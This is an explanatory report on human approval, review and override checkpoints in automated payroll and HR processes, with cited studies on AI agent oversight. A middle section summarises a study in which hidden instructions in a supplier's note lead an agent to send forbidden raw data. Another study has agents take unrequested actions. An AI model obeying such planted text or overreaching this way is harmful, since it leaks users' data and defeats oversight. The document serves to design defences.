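# Approval, review and override: human checkpoints in automated workplace processes

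## What approval, review and override checkpoints are

A human checkpoint is a defined point at which a person can change what an automated process does or has done. For example, when someone leaves a job, software can do most of the work of calculating final wages and other sums owed and recovering equipment kept at home, but it can make mistakes, so the employer has to decide where a person steps in. An approval checkpoint holds an action until someone agrees to it. With a review checkpoint, the action goes ahead and someone examines the results later. With an override checkpoint, the process keeps running while someone has the power to stop or change it.

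Suppose a warehouse supervisor resigns and leaves partway through a month. Payroll software calculates her wages for the days she worked that month, adds pay for nine days of unused holiday, subtracts what she still owes on a travel loan and prepares a bank payment. A second program emails her every three days until the equipment register lists her laptop as returned.

Her employer might put an approval checkpoint on the payment. The process then waits, and the money moves only if an authorised person, such as the payroll manager, agrees. If the manager is off sick and nobody covers for him, the supervisor goes unpaid, possibly past a legal deadline. But when he reviews the payment, everything can still be changed, including the holiday balance, the loan deduction and the account number. The request has to reach him before the money goes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026),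 a survey of AI systems that act in digital and physical settings, describes a request that arrives after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

The employer could instead pay every leaver automatically and have a payroll specialist check ten of the month's forty calculations afterwards. In a review checkpoint like this, the action takes effect first, and a person then examines some or all of the results and has errors corrected. If the specialist never does the review, the payments stand, right or wrong, and probably nobody notices. How much the review helps depends on reversibility, the share of an error's harm that someone can still undo after finding it. The specialist can top up an underpayment the following week, though the supervisor may have missed a rent payment by then. Recovering an overpayment from someone who has already left may be harder.

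The laptop emails suit an override checkpoint. They go out by default, and an authorised person may stop them, or replace or reverse what the program has done. An HR coordinator who hears that the supervisor posted the laptop on Monday can switch the reminders off before the register is updated. If she is away, the next email still goes out. She can prevent later emails but can only apologise for those already sent.

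| | Approval | Review | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action wait? | Yes, until someone agrees | No | No, beyond any short period for objections |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The action does not take effect | The result stands, errors included | The process carries on |
| Who may act? | Someone with authority to agree or refuse | Someone with the job of examining results, who corrects errors or has others correct them | Someone with authority to stop the process or change its output |
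| What can still be changed? | The whole action | Whatever harm is still reversible | Later steps, and any past output that is still reversible |

Checkpoints that look alike on a screen can differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose two payroll systems show a manager the same list of payments on the same afternoon. One sends the payments at five o'clock unless he cancels them, and the other sends them only once he approves. On an ordinary day, he reads the list, approves it if required, and the money goes out either way. If he is ill, the first system still pays everyone, while the second pays no one. The first has an override checkpoint, even though the manager may think he is approving the payments.

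In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find this same break in an influential older scale that ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. On the scale this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the kind of role the person has, from a gate the action must pass through to a switch that can stop it.

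### In the loop, on the loop, and "human review"

Writers on AI more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The phrases are not used consistently. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists have applied "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The inconsistency is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. A software vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

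Baum and Laux propose a stricter usage, in which a person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. An approval checkpoint therefore puts a person in the loop, and an override checkpoint puts a person on the loop.

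Review is also an on-the-loop role. Baum and Laux divide these roles by timing. In the synchronous form, a person watches operations live and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous form, a person reads daily logs or carries out weekly audits. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) worked asynchronously, reading records of students' conversations with an AI system and giving structured feedback on its answers. On Baum and Laux's account, asynchronous work changes how the system behaves in future but not the decision already made. A payroll review has to change both. If the software left two days of holiday out of the supervisor's pay, the specialist should have someone fix the rule and also get the supervisor her money.

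Some people influence a process without seeing individual cases. Baum and Laux describe an anticipatory role, in which someone sets limits before the system runs. A payroll director who caps automatic payments has this role. The cap can determine which payments go to a checkpoint, but it doesn't check how any payment was calculated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and examine aggregate performance, and warns that they notice harm to individuals late. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human-in-command", but neither term specifies whether a particular payment is held at a checkpoint.

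"Review" is the word most likely to mislead, because in a law it often means a check before the decision takes effect. In 2026, California lawmakers passed a bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would require a person to "review and corroborate" a decision to fire or discipline an employee if the employer relied mainly on software to reach it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, on the California State Senate's site. Mondaq, a legal news outlet, explained while the bill was still moving through the legislature that the reviewer would need to evaluate the relevant information independently before the employer acts. Because this check comes before the action, it counts as approval under the definitions above.

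*N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* uses "review" more broadly. Its definition of "meaningful human review" includes the power to approve, deny or modify a decision that an automated tool has recommended or made. Because a recommended decision has not yet taken effect but one already made may have, the phrase could describe any of the three checkpoints. The section excludes automated employment tools, which the state defines separately. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), is closer to override. It calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

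The type of checkpoint determines what a person can change, but not how carefully they check. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but add that a person who clicks "approve" without real judgement provides no oversight. Whether the person catches errors has to be measured separately.

### Fixed rules and agents

The supervisor's payroll software follows rules set in advance. It multiplies a leaver's unused days by a daily rate, subtracts any loan, creates a payment file and sends the file to the bank. Because these steps are fixed, her employer can put a checkpoint between creating the file and sending it, and every leaver's pay will pass through it.

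An AI agent, by contrast, is a program, usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. An agent asked to process the supervisor's departure might read her contract, look up her holiday, find a mismatch between two records, change one of them and prepare the payment. For the next leaver, it might email the line manager about the mismatch instead. Nobody specified either sequence in advance. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), explicit code largely limits what conventional software can do, while agents propose actions that no designer listed.

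Luo and Leon-Garcia used their prototype to run three agent applications from written specifications (a research assistant, an emergency-response coordinator and a supply-chain manager) and logged what the agents did. In 25 runs each, the emergency and supply-chain applications never took the same path twice, and the research assistant took 22 different paths. The counts do not measure how large the differences were, and Luo and Leon-Garcia present them as a description of the prototype, not an evaluation. Still, an employer will have trouble placing a checkpoint "after step four" if step four changes from run to run. Mitchell and colleagues note more generally that developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions and failures, because they build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the familiar in-the-loop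 and on-the-loop models came out of systems that had identifiable points for a person to intervene.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's three applications, agents averaged about 17 to 32 tool calls per run, depending on the application. A tool is a function that the agent uses to fetch data or act on another system. None of the three applications did HR work, but at the same rate, forty leavers a month would produce roughly 700 to 1,300 requests if every call needed approval.

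Attaching the checkpoint to a kind of action is more workable. Luo and Leon-Garcia place a control layer between the agents and their tools, which holds any call that the specification marks for human permission. In their sample specification, an agent has to wait before it writes a note, whatever steps it took beforehand. A payroll system could likewise hold every call to the bank-payment function, so the agent could prepare the payment in any order but would still have to wait before making it. Their design also lets an agent ask for a person when it is uncertain, and lets the program that coordinates the agents bring someone in when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual. Luo and Leon-Garcia call all of these "review", but they are approval checkpoints because the relevant action pauses each time. The three applications averaged between 1.3 and 9.3 such pauses per run. A script approved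 them all, so the runs tested whether the pauses worked but did not test human judgement.

This solves only part of the problem. Some harm comes from a combination of actions that are each acceptable alone. Reading an employee's bank details and emailing an outside pension provider are both ordinary payroll work for an agent, but doing the first and then the second may be a leak. Harm can also start before the action that is held for approval. Suppose the agent wrongly cuts the supervisor's holiday balance from nine days to four, and nobody had marked changes to leave records as needing approval. The payment that reaches the payroll manager will match the altered record. Approving the agent's plan at the outset would not help him either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details.

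Engineers who build agents have arrived at a similar division of checkpoints. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a survey dated April 2026, describe three common patterns:

- approval before execution, in which the agent pauses before each potentially consequential action;
- review after execution, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues;
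- escalation on a trigger, in which the agent runs alone until a specific risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask.

The list only partly matches approval, review and override. An agent that escalates stops and waits for an answer, so escalation is an approval checkpoint that most cases never reach. Override, where the process continues unless someone steps in, is not listed separately. The list's version of review is also ambiguous. If the agent has calculated final pay but cannot commit the payment until someone inspects and accepts it, the payment is waiting for approval.

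### Several checkpoints in one process

An employer can combine different types of checkpoint in a single departure. The supervisor's payment can wait for the payroll manager's approval, while her laptop reminders go out unless the HR coordinator stops them. A month later, the payroll specialist can review a sample of both. The Singapore Consensus recommends combining approval, live monitoring and batch review in proportions that depend on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests keeping individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

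A single payment can pass through all three checkpoints. The manager approves it on Thursday, a colleague in finance can still withdraw it before the bank file goes out on Friday, and the specialist reviews it in the next month's sample.

Whether a checkpoint counts as approval, review or override depends on the action it applies to. When the payroll manager opens the supervisor's calculation, the software has already finished it, so he is reviewing the calculation. He is also approving the payment, which cannot go out until he acts. Baum and Laux describe a similar overlap in a self-driving car. The driver has to confirm each lane change, can override the car's chosen route, and may be able to adjust the emergency braking only in advance because it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver has three different roles, so whether the driver is "in the loop" depends on which part of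 the driving one means. Similarly, "our final-pay process has human review" is vague until the employer specifies which actions wait for a person and which do not.

Combining roles in one person can also weaken oversight. Baum and Laux warn that someone whose action keeps a process moving may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. If the manager who approved the supervisor's pay also draws the monthly sample, he is checking his own decisions. Baum and Laux suggest giving the wider review to someone independent or, where a small employer has nobody else, designing the system to flag when the manager's decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

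## How an approval checkpoint works

A change to an employee's bank details is a good case for an approval checkpoint because it takes seconds to make and redirects every later payment.

Suppose payroll receives an email in the warehouse supervisor's name a week before her final pay is due, saying she has switched banks and giving a new account number. She may well have written it, but Mondaq's *Everything you need to know about payroll diversion* describes a fraud that begins with the same kind of email. Criminals break into an employee's email account, or set up a similar address, and ask HR or the payroll provider to change where the employee's pay goes.

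### From request to record

If software handles these emails, an approval checkpoint works roughly like this:

1. The software proposes a change. It finds the supervisor's record and drafts an entry with the new account number, but leaves the live record alone.
2. It saves its state (the draft, the email and the point it has reached) so that it can resume hours or days later. In one design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, set out in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the workflow also issues a token, a code that identifies this one paused request.
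3. It sends the request to someone with authority to decide, in this case the payroll manager.
4. It shows him the proposed change and the evidence for it.
5. He answers yes or no, or edits the change.
6. If he says yes, the approval program returns his answer with the token, and the software updates the record. If he says no, the old account number stays.
7. The software logs the request, his name, his decision, and the times at which it notified him and he replied.

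None of this establishes who sent the email. A procedure from UW System (2019, revised July 2025), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, requires staff to confirm the person's identity through a separate channel when a request arrives by email or fax. They can phone the employee on her university-issued number, for example, or check her photo identification on a video call. Replying to the email or calling a number that appears only in it doesn't count, since a fraudster would control both. Staff must also record what they did, who did it and when, whom they contacted, and the outcome. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Fight Payroll Direct Deposit Fraud* suggests asking for the old account number as well.

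In the supervisor's case, the payroll specialist could make the phone call, and the manager would see the record of it next to the proposed change. An employee who is leaving may have already returned her work phone and lost access to her work email, so the employer needs a personal number that it had before the request arrived.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of how people control AI agents, describes some products that let the approver answer only yes or no and others that let the approver attach comments or modifications. If the manager corrects a digit in the account number himself, nobody else has checked what he typed. In the daily assistant tested with users in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), the agent directly carries out whatever action the user specifies. That is fine for setting an alarm, but in payroll a corrected account number should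 go back into the queue as a new proposal for someone else to approve.

### Who may approve

It goes to someone else because of separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the aim is to ensure that no one person controls all critical stages of a process. If the specialist could both enter and approve a new account number, she could send the supervisor's pay to her own account.

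Software can enforce the rule by refusing an approval from the person who prepared the change. This is harder when an AI agent enters the change. If the specialist tells an agent to update the supervisor's details and the agent then asks the specialist to confirm, the process has an approval checkpoint but no separation of duties, because she both started and approved the change. AWS notes that the confirmation prompts built into its agent service suit cases where the user is also the approver. For separate approvers, it suggests a workflow that pauses and sends the request elsewhere.

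Many employers also set value thresholds. The payroll manager might approve payments up to £5,000 alone but need the finance director's agreement for anything larger. Someone could get round this limit by splitting a £9,000 payment in two, so the software should add up the payments to each person over a period. A value threshold can't cover changes to bank details, because they have no amount, so the employer has to list them as an action that always needs approval.

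Two-person approval makes fraud harder because two people would have to collude or both miss it, but naming two approvers on a request may not mean that both have to decide. In the access-approval system that Microsoft documents, when several approvers share a stage, the first decision completes the request, so an employer that wants two decisions needs two stages. One Identity, which sells similar software, lets the employer set how many approvers must decide. But if the request passes to fallback approvers, only one of them has to decide, so a two-person rule can become a one-person rule when the usual approvers are away. Giving the two people different things to check also helps. For example, one could confirm that the specialist called a number already on file, while the other compares the new account number with the signed form.

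*Delegate approvals and access reviews in My Access (Preview)* (2026) describes a Microsoft preview feature that lets an approver name a deputy for a set period. The deputy can't pass requests on to anyone else and receives only those assigned after the delegation begins. If the payroll manager falls ill on Monday night and names a deputy on Tuesday, a request that reached him on Monday stays with him, and someone has to reassign it or submit it again. The deputy also must not be the specialist who prepared the change, which may rule out the obvious person in a small payroll team.

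### When nobody answers

An approval checkpoint needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. Usually, a request that gets no answer is denied. For requests to activate certain administrator roles, Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours, after which the person who wants the role must submit a new request. Other systems, such as One Identity, let the customer choose whether requests are granted or denied automatically after a set time. If the customer chooses to grant them, the checkpoint becomes an override checkpoint, even if it is still labelled as an approval.

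The time limit may also last longer than it appears to. One Identity counts only working hours by default, leaving out weekends and public holidays. With eight-hour days, a 24-hour limit that starts on Thursday morning would run until Monday evening. When there are several approvers, the system waits until the time has run out for all of them.

Refusing by default protects the supervisor if the email is fraudulent, but it may harm her if she really has switched banks and closed her old account. The change lapses, the payment goes to the closed account and comes back, and she can't pay her rent.

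Missed approvals can also go unnoticed for a long time when nobody monitors pending requests. At the US Government Publishing Office, auditors found that nobody had given final approval to the personnel paperwork for an employee who had left. A supervisor signed off only after the auditors raised the issue, more than 171 days after the employee left and 110 days after every other required review was complete. The finding concerns one employee, and the auditors didn't mention any loss to that person.

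Instead of immediately refusing an unanswered request, the software can escalate it to someone else. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends setting time limits after which a request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, and monitoring how many requests are waiting. AWS says elsewhere that the safe default is typically to block the action. Blocking final pay is safe only for a while, so the employer should set the time limits by working backwards from the payment date. If the bank file goes out on Friday at noon, a request made on Monday could pass to a deputy on Wednesday morning and to the finance director on Thursday morning. That leaves a day to call the supervisor and arrange another way to pay her if nobody can confirm the account.

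### Approving the exact action

Approval has to cover the exact action that the software will carry out, including the employee, account and start date for a bank change, or the amount and recipient for a payment. Any difference should cancel the approval and send the request back. Suppose the manager approves an account number ending in 4417, but before the software writes it to the record, a second email arrives and the agent changes the draft to a number ending in 9032. If his approval covers "the supervisor's bank change" in general, the new number goes through without anyone having seen it.

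Research on coding agents has found that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software then executes. For electronic payments, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires payment firms to tie the authorisation code to the amount and payee the customer approved, so changing either makes the code invalid. This rule doesn't bind employers, but they can copy its design by storing the approved details with the approval and comparing them with the action just before it runs.

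The comparison should include circumstances as well as details. If the manager approves on Tuesday and the supervisor phones on Wednesday to say that she never sent the email, the approved account number still matches the draft. Someone needs to be able to withdraw the approval before the change takes effect.

### What the approver needs to see

An approver can only judge what is on the screen or easy to reach from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handle files, and in 31 of them part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Similarly, a payroll prompt that reads "Update record 20731?" doesn't show what will change in the record.

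AWS recommends that an approval request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. For the supervisor's bank change, the manager would need the old and new account numbers, the original email, the record of the phone call, and the amount and date of the next payment. The agent's reasoning is the least useful of AWS's four items on its own, because an agent fooled by a fraudulent email will give a sensible-sounding reason for the change.

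*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval screen matters when an action looks harmless alone but completes something the user has forbidden. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who can't see where the data came from.

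The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half on legitimate requests and half on unsafe ones, across email and calendar, document, and purchasing tasks. The first and simplest interface showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of events in time order. The fourth organized the same facts as the third around the action's consequences. It put the user's instructions at the top and stated in one place what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the supporting events, but it didn't indicate whether the action broke the rules.

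| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

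Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Rearranging that information cut them by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new layout may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. It did seem to save a few seconds compared with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either layout.

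The study has other limitations. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and don't report assigning people to interfaces at random. The consequence statements were always correct, so the study didn't test what happens when a confident summary is wrong. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas a payroll manager might approve hundreds of genuine changes before seeing a fraudulent one, and his attention may fade by then.

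Still, the extra information seems to add little time. Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence layout than with the simplest interface, or 11 minutes a month for forty leavers. Even with the best layout, though, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the employer shouldn't rely on the approver to catch what software can catch. In a separate test without human participants, Hossain and colleagues added an automatic block on actions that broke the user's instructions or that the software couldn't verify. For one agent, the block cut runs ending in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. A payroll system could similarly block a bank change from being sent for approval until someone has recorded an identity check.

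### Steps, plans and templates

Instead of approving one action at a time, the manager could approve the agent's whole plan for the supervisor's departure: check her holiday, calculate her pay, update her bank details and make the payment. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. However, Anthropic published these figures while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, and most of the prompts were probably safe to approve. Users may also reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the figures don't show that people catch more errors in plans.

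A plan also leaves out whatever the agent hasn't found yet. The supervisor's plan that the manager approves on Monday may list "update bank details" without an account number, because the agent hasn't opened the email. The manager can usefully agree to the order of work, or notice that the travel loan is missing, but the bank change and the payment still need their own approvals.

Pausing at a few chosen points is a compromise between checking every step and checking once. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and correct the agents' mistakes. They compared an agent that asked for confirmation only at the end with one that also paused at intermediate points, chosen with a mathematical model to keep the expected total time low. People finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate pauses, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.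 When someone finds a mistake early, the agent has less work to redo. The study measured time and preference, not how many harmful actions the pauses would prevent. Its results suggest checking the supervisor's holiday balance before the software uses it to calculate a payment.

Templates suit messages that repeat. The HR coordinator could approve the laptop reminder once, with blanks for the leaver's name, the equipment and the return address. Her approval should also cover who receives it, how often, and when the reminders stop. After that, the software fills in the blanks and sends each email without further approval. If anyone changes the wording, she must approve it again. An agent that writes a new email each time has no template for her to approve, only general permission to write to people.

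AWS similarly advises that any approval covering future actions should apply to a specific command, a fixed pattern of details or a particular resource, and that the employer should be able to audit and revoke it. Riskier actions should either be ineligible for such approval or need confirming again at intervals. AWS warns against approving all future actions of a given type without limits, because that removes human oversight of them.

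Permissions set in advance can reduce the number of decisions by less than people expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model cleared some actions and passed on the rest. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once setup time was included. People who set rules also blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% among those who decided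 on each action separately.

They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Yan can't say why they approved so many, and nobody's real money or data was at stake. But an employer that wants fewer prompts will need to decide more in advance, with rules that either allow an action within tight limits or forbid it.

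The laptop reminder can have a rule like that because its wording stays the same and a mistaken email does little harm. A bank-detail change can't have one because the manager has to check the account number, which is different each time.

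## How a review checkpoint works

If no one approves a payment before it goes out, the employer can find a mistake only by checking afterwards. Suppose the employer automatically pays all forty people who left that month, including the warehouse supervisor. She had nine days of unused holiday, but the payroll software doesn't count the two she carried over from last year and pays her for seven.

### From log to repaired rule

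A review that puts this right has six steps:

1. The software logs the payment and what it used to calculate it, including her holiday balance, daily rate and loan, and the version of the rule it applied.
2. The payroll specialist selects the cases she will check, and the supervisor's is one of them.
3. She compares the payment with a standard, such as her own calculation from the contract and leave records.
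4. She has the error corrected, so the supervisor gets two more days' pay.
5. She looks for other leavers who lost carried-over days.
6. Whoever maintains the software repairs the rule and tests it.

The log has to keep the figures as they stood on the day of the payment. Without them, if someone has since updated the supervisor's leave record, the specialist can't tell whether the software miscalculated or worked correctly from a wrong balance. When an agent does the work, the log should also show which records it opened, because the mistake may come from its failure to open one.

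The standard has to come from outside the software. If the specialist starts from the seven days in the payroll file, she will multiply seven by the daily rate, get the same answer as the software and pass the payment. The employer should also decide beforehand what counts as an error, for example any difference above £1, so that error rates can be compared from month to month.

A correction is itself a payment, so someone other than the specialist should approve it. The specialist should also check the figure again a few days later, because if the payroll system copies balances from the leave system every night, it could restore the wrong one.

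She can find the other leavers by searching the log for everyone who left with carried-over days after the faulty rule took effect. If thirty people did in the past year, the employer owes money to all of them, even if her samples included only two or three. The repaired rule then needs testing on old cases, including ones the software got right, because a change that adds the supervisor's missing days could count someone else's twice.

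### Which cases to review

The specialist could check the payments for all forty leavers each month. At fifteen minutes each, this full review would take her ten hours a month. Only full review guarantees that someone will look at every leaver's payment, but it won't work for thousands of reminder emails.

A random sample gives every case the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is an estimate of the overall rate. The software should select the sample, because if the specialist picks ten payments that look odd, or the first ten on the list, she can't draw conclusions about the other thirty.

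A risk-weighted sample takes more of the cases that are likelier to be wrong or would do more harm. Suppose 400 people leave over ten months and 40 of them have loans to repay. The specialist checks all 40 and finds six errors, then checks a random 36 of the other 360 and finds one. Seven errors in 76 cases looks like a rate of about 9%. But each of the 36 stands for ten leavers, so a better estimate is 6 + 10 = 16 errors among 400, or 4%. (With only one error in the second group, the estimate is still rough.)

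Exceptions can also trigger a review. The software might flag any departing employee whose holiday pay is zero, or an employee might complain. In some places, workers have a legal right to request a review. Flags catch only the problems that someone anticipated, and people who were paid too much may be less likely to complain than those paid too little. The employer therefore also needs to review a random sample of unflagged cases.

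### How many cases to check

Let *p* be the share of cases that contain an error and *d* the detection rate, the share of real errors that the specialist catches. In any randomly chosen case, the chance that she finds an error is *pd*. The chance that she finds nothing is 1 − *pd*, and the chance that she finds nothing in *n* cases is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. Her chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

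1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If 1% of final payments are wrong, the formula gives these results:

| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error if she catches all of them | Chance if she catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| 120 | 70.1% | 57.0% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 87.8% |
| 427 | 98.6% | 95.0% |

At ten cases a month, the specialist would need two and a half years to check 299 cases and more than three and a half years to check 427. If she checked all forty leavers each month, she would need about eight months for 299 cases and about eleven for 427.

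A sample does even less for an individual leaver. The supervisor's case has a one-in-four chance of being among the ten that the specialist checks. If the specialist catches 70% of the errors in those cases, she has a 17.5% chance of finding the supervisor's missing holiday pay. Small samples are useful for monitoring the software, but most leavers with a wrong payment will have to notice the error themselves.

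By the same arithmetic, if the specialist checks 300 random cases perfectly and finds no errors, the employer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If she catches only 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

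These figures assume that the specialist draws cases at random from a large pool, that the process doesn't change while she is sampling, and that she is equally likely to catch any error. If she doesn't know that carried-over days count, she will miss that mistake every time, even if she checks 3,000 cases. A second reviewer might find it, and so might a test in which someone places known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

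### Reviewing in time

A review has to happen within the correction window, the time between the action and the moment its harm can no longer be undone. Suppose the supervisor's rent is due fourteen days after her final pay. If the specialist needs two days to work through the cases and a top-up takes three days to arrive, the reviews can be at most nine days apart. Checking every payment weekly would work. With a monthly review, the supervisor would still get her money, but possibly after she had missed the rent.

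The time available to correct a mistake depends on the harm it causes. An employer can correct a payslip months later, but if money has gone to a fraudster's account, the employer may have only hours before the fraudster moves it. A weekly review is therefore no substitute for approving such payments before they are made.

Sampling also delays the discovery of errors. At an error rate of 1%, even a perfect checker needs to check 100 cases on average to find the first error, which takes ten months at ten cases a month. If the employer relies on review to protect each leaver, the specialist has to check every case, or the software has to reliably flag the wrong ones.

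### Phoenix

Canada's federal government has spent ten years correcting pay errors after they happen. In 2016 it replaced a 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix and moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies into a single centre. Employees immediately began receiving late or incorrect payments, or none at all, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026).

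The government had eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors, and the new centre had 460. It also hadn't simplified its pay rules first, so staff still had to process some kinds of pay by hand. Officials later picked out the rule for paying out unused leave when someone quits as one to simplify, but by September 2025 they had not agreed on a change with the unions.

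Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs Phoenix, gives its own account in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Its deputy minister blamed the failure on underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and centralise the staff at the same time. The briefing attributes about 70% of overpayments to changes entered or processed late.

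According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, each department using Phoenix reviews and authorises its employees' pay before the money goes out. But if nobody has yet entered the end of a temporary promotion, the salary for that promotion may look normal to whoever authorises it.

The official figures on accuracy look contradictory. The auditors report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay, or in their pay for temporarily doing a higher-level job, during 2024–25. The department gives "pay accuracy" of 98.4% for 2025. If that means the share of payments that were right, the two could both be true. Employees receive about 26 payments a year, and with a 1.6% chance of error each time, about 34% of them would have at least one wrong payment. (Real errors tend to repeat from one payday to the next, so this is only a rough comparison.)

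The size of the backlog also depends on how it is counted. On 30 September 2025 the auditors found 233,653 overdue transactions, 66% of them more than a year old, affecting 133,619 employees. Six days earlier, the department counted 186,000 transactions outside its service standards. The auditors included time and transactions that the department leaves out. The department stops its clock, even though the employee is still waiting, while staff verify their work or wait for documents.

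By 25 March 2026, the department had 206,000 transactions waiting, 412,000 fewer than at the peak in January 2018. They included ordinary pay changes, not only errors, and 65,000 were general inquiries or had no effect on pay. But 92,000 were more than a year old, and the department had aimed to have none that old by March 2026. In the latest month it processed 104,000 transactions and received 94,000, so most of its processing only offset new arrivals.

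Late transactions are also more complex and take more effort to process accurately. It may already be too late to correct some errors. The briefing mentions overpayments that the government has written off under a six-year legal limit, and in September 2025 about 7% of the backlog was more than six years old.

The Government of Canada hopes that automation will free advisers for complex cases, but its work to automate 160,000 cases was only 9% complete at the end of 2025, according to its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. It also plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, starting with three organisations in 2027–28 and finishing by March 2031. The auditors concluded that officials had managed the replacement adequately so far, but warned that any backlog left at the switch could carry existing errors into the new system.

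### When an AI agent made the error

If an agent underpaid the supervisor, the specialist might ask the agent to fix its own mistake. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents do this in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated tasks, in areas such as telecom support, banking and personal apps, and restored the records to their state just after each mistake. Twelve models then took over, two of them on only 75 of the mistakes. Each model tried each of its cases four times, with different amounts of help, for a total of 5,760 attempts.

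For a full recovery, the agent had to correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, it also had to tell the customer about the error and follow the rules on what it was allowed to do.

| Help given | All models: error corrected | All models: full recovery | Best model: error corrected | Best model: full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
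| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

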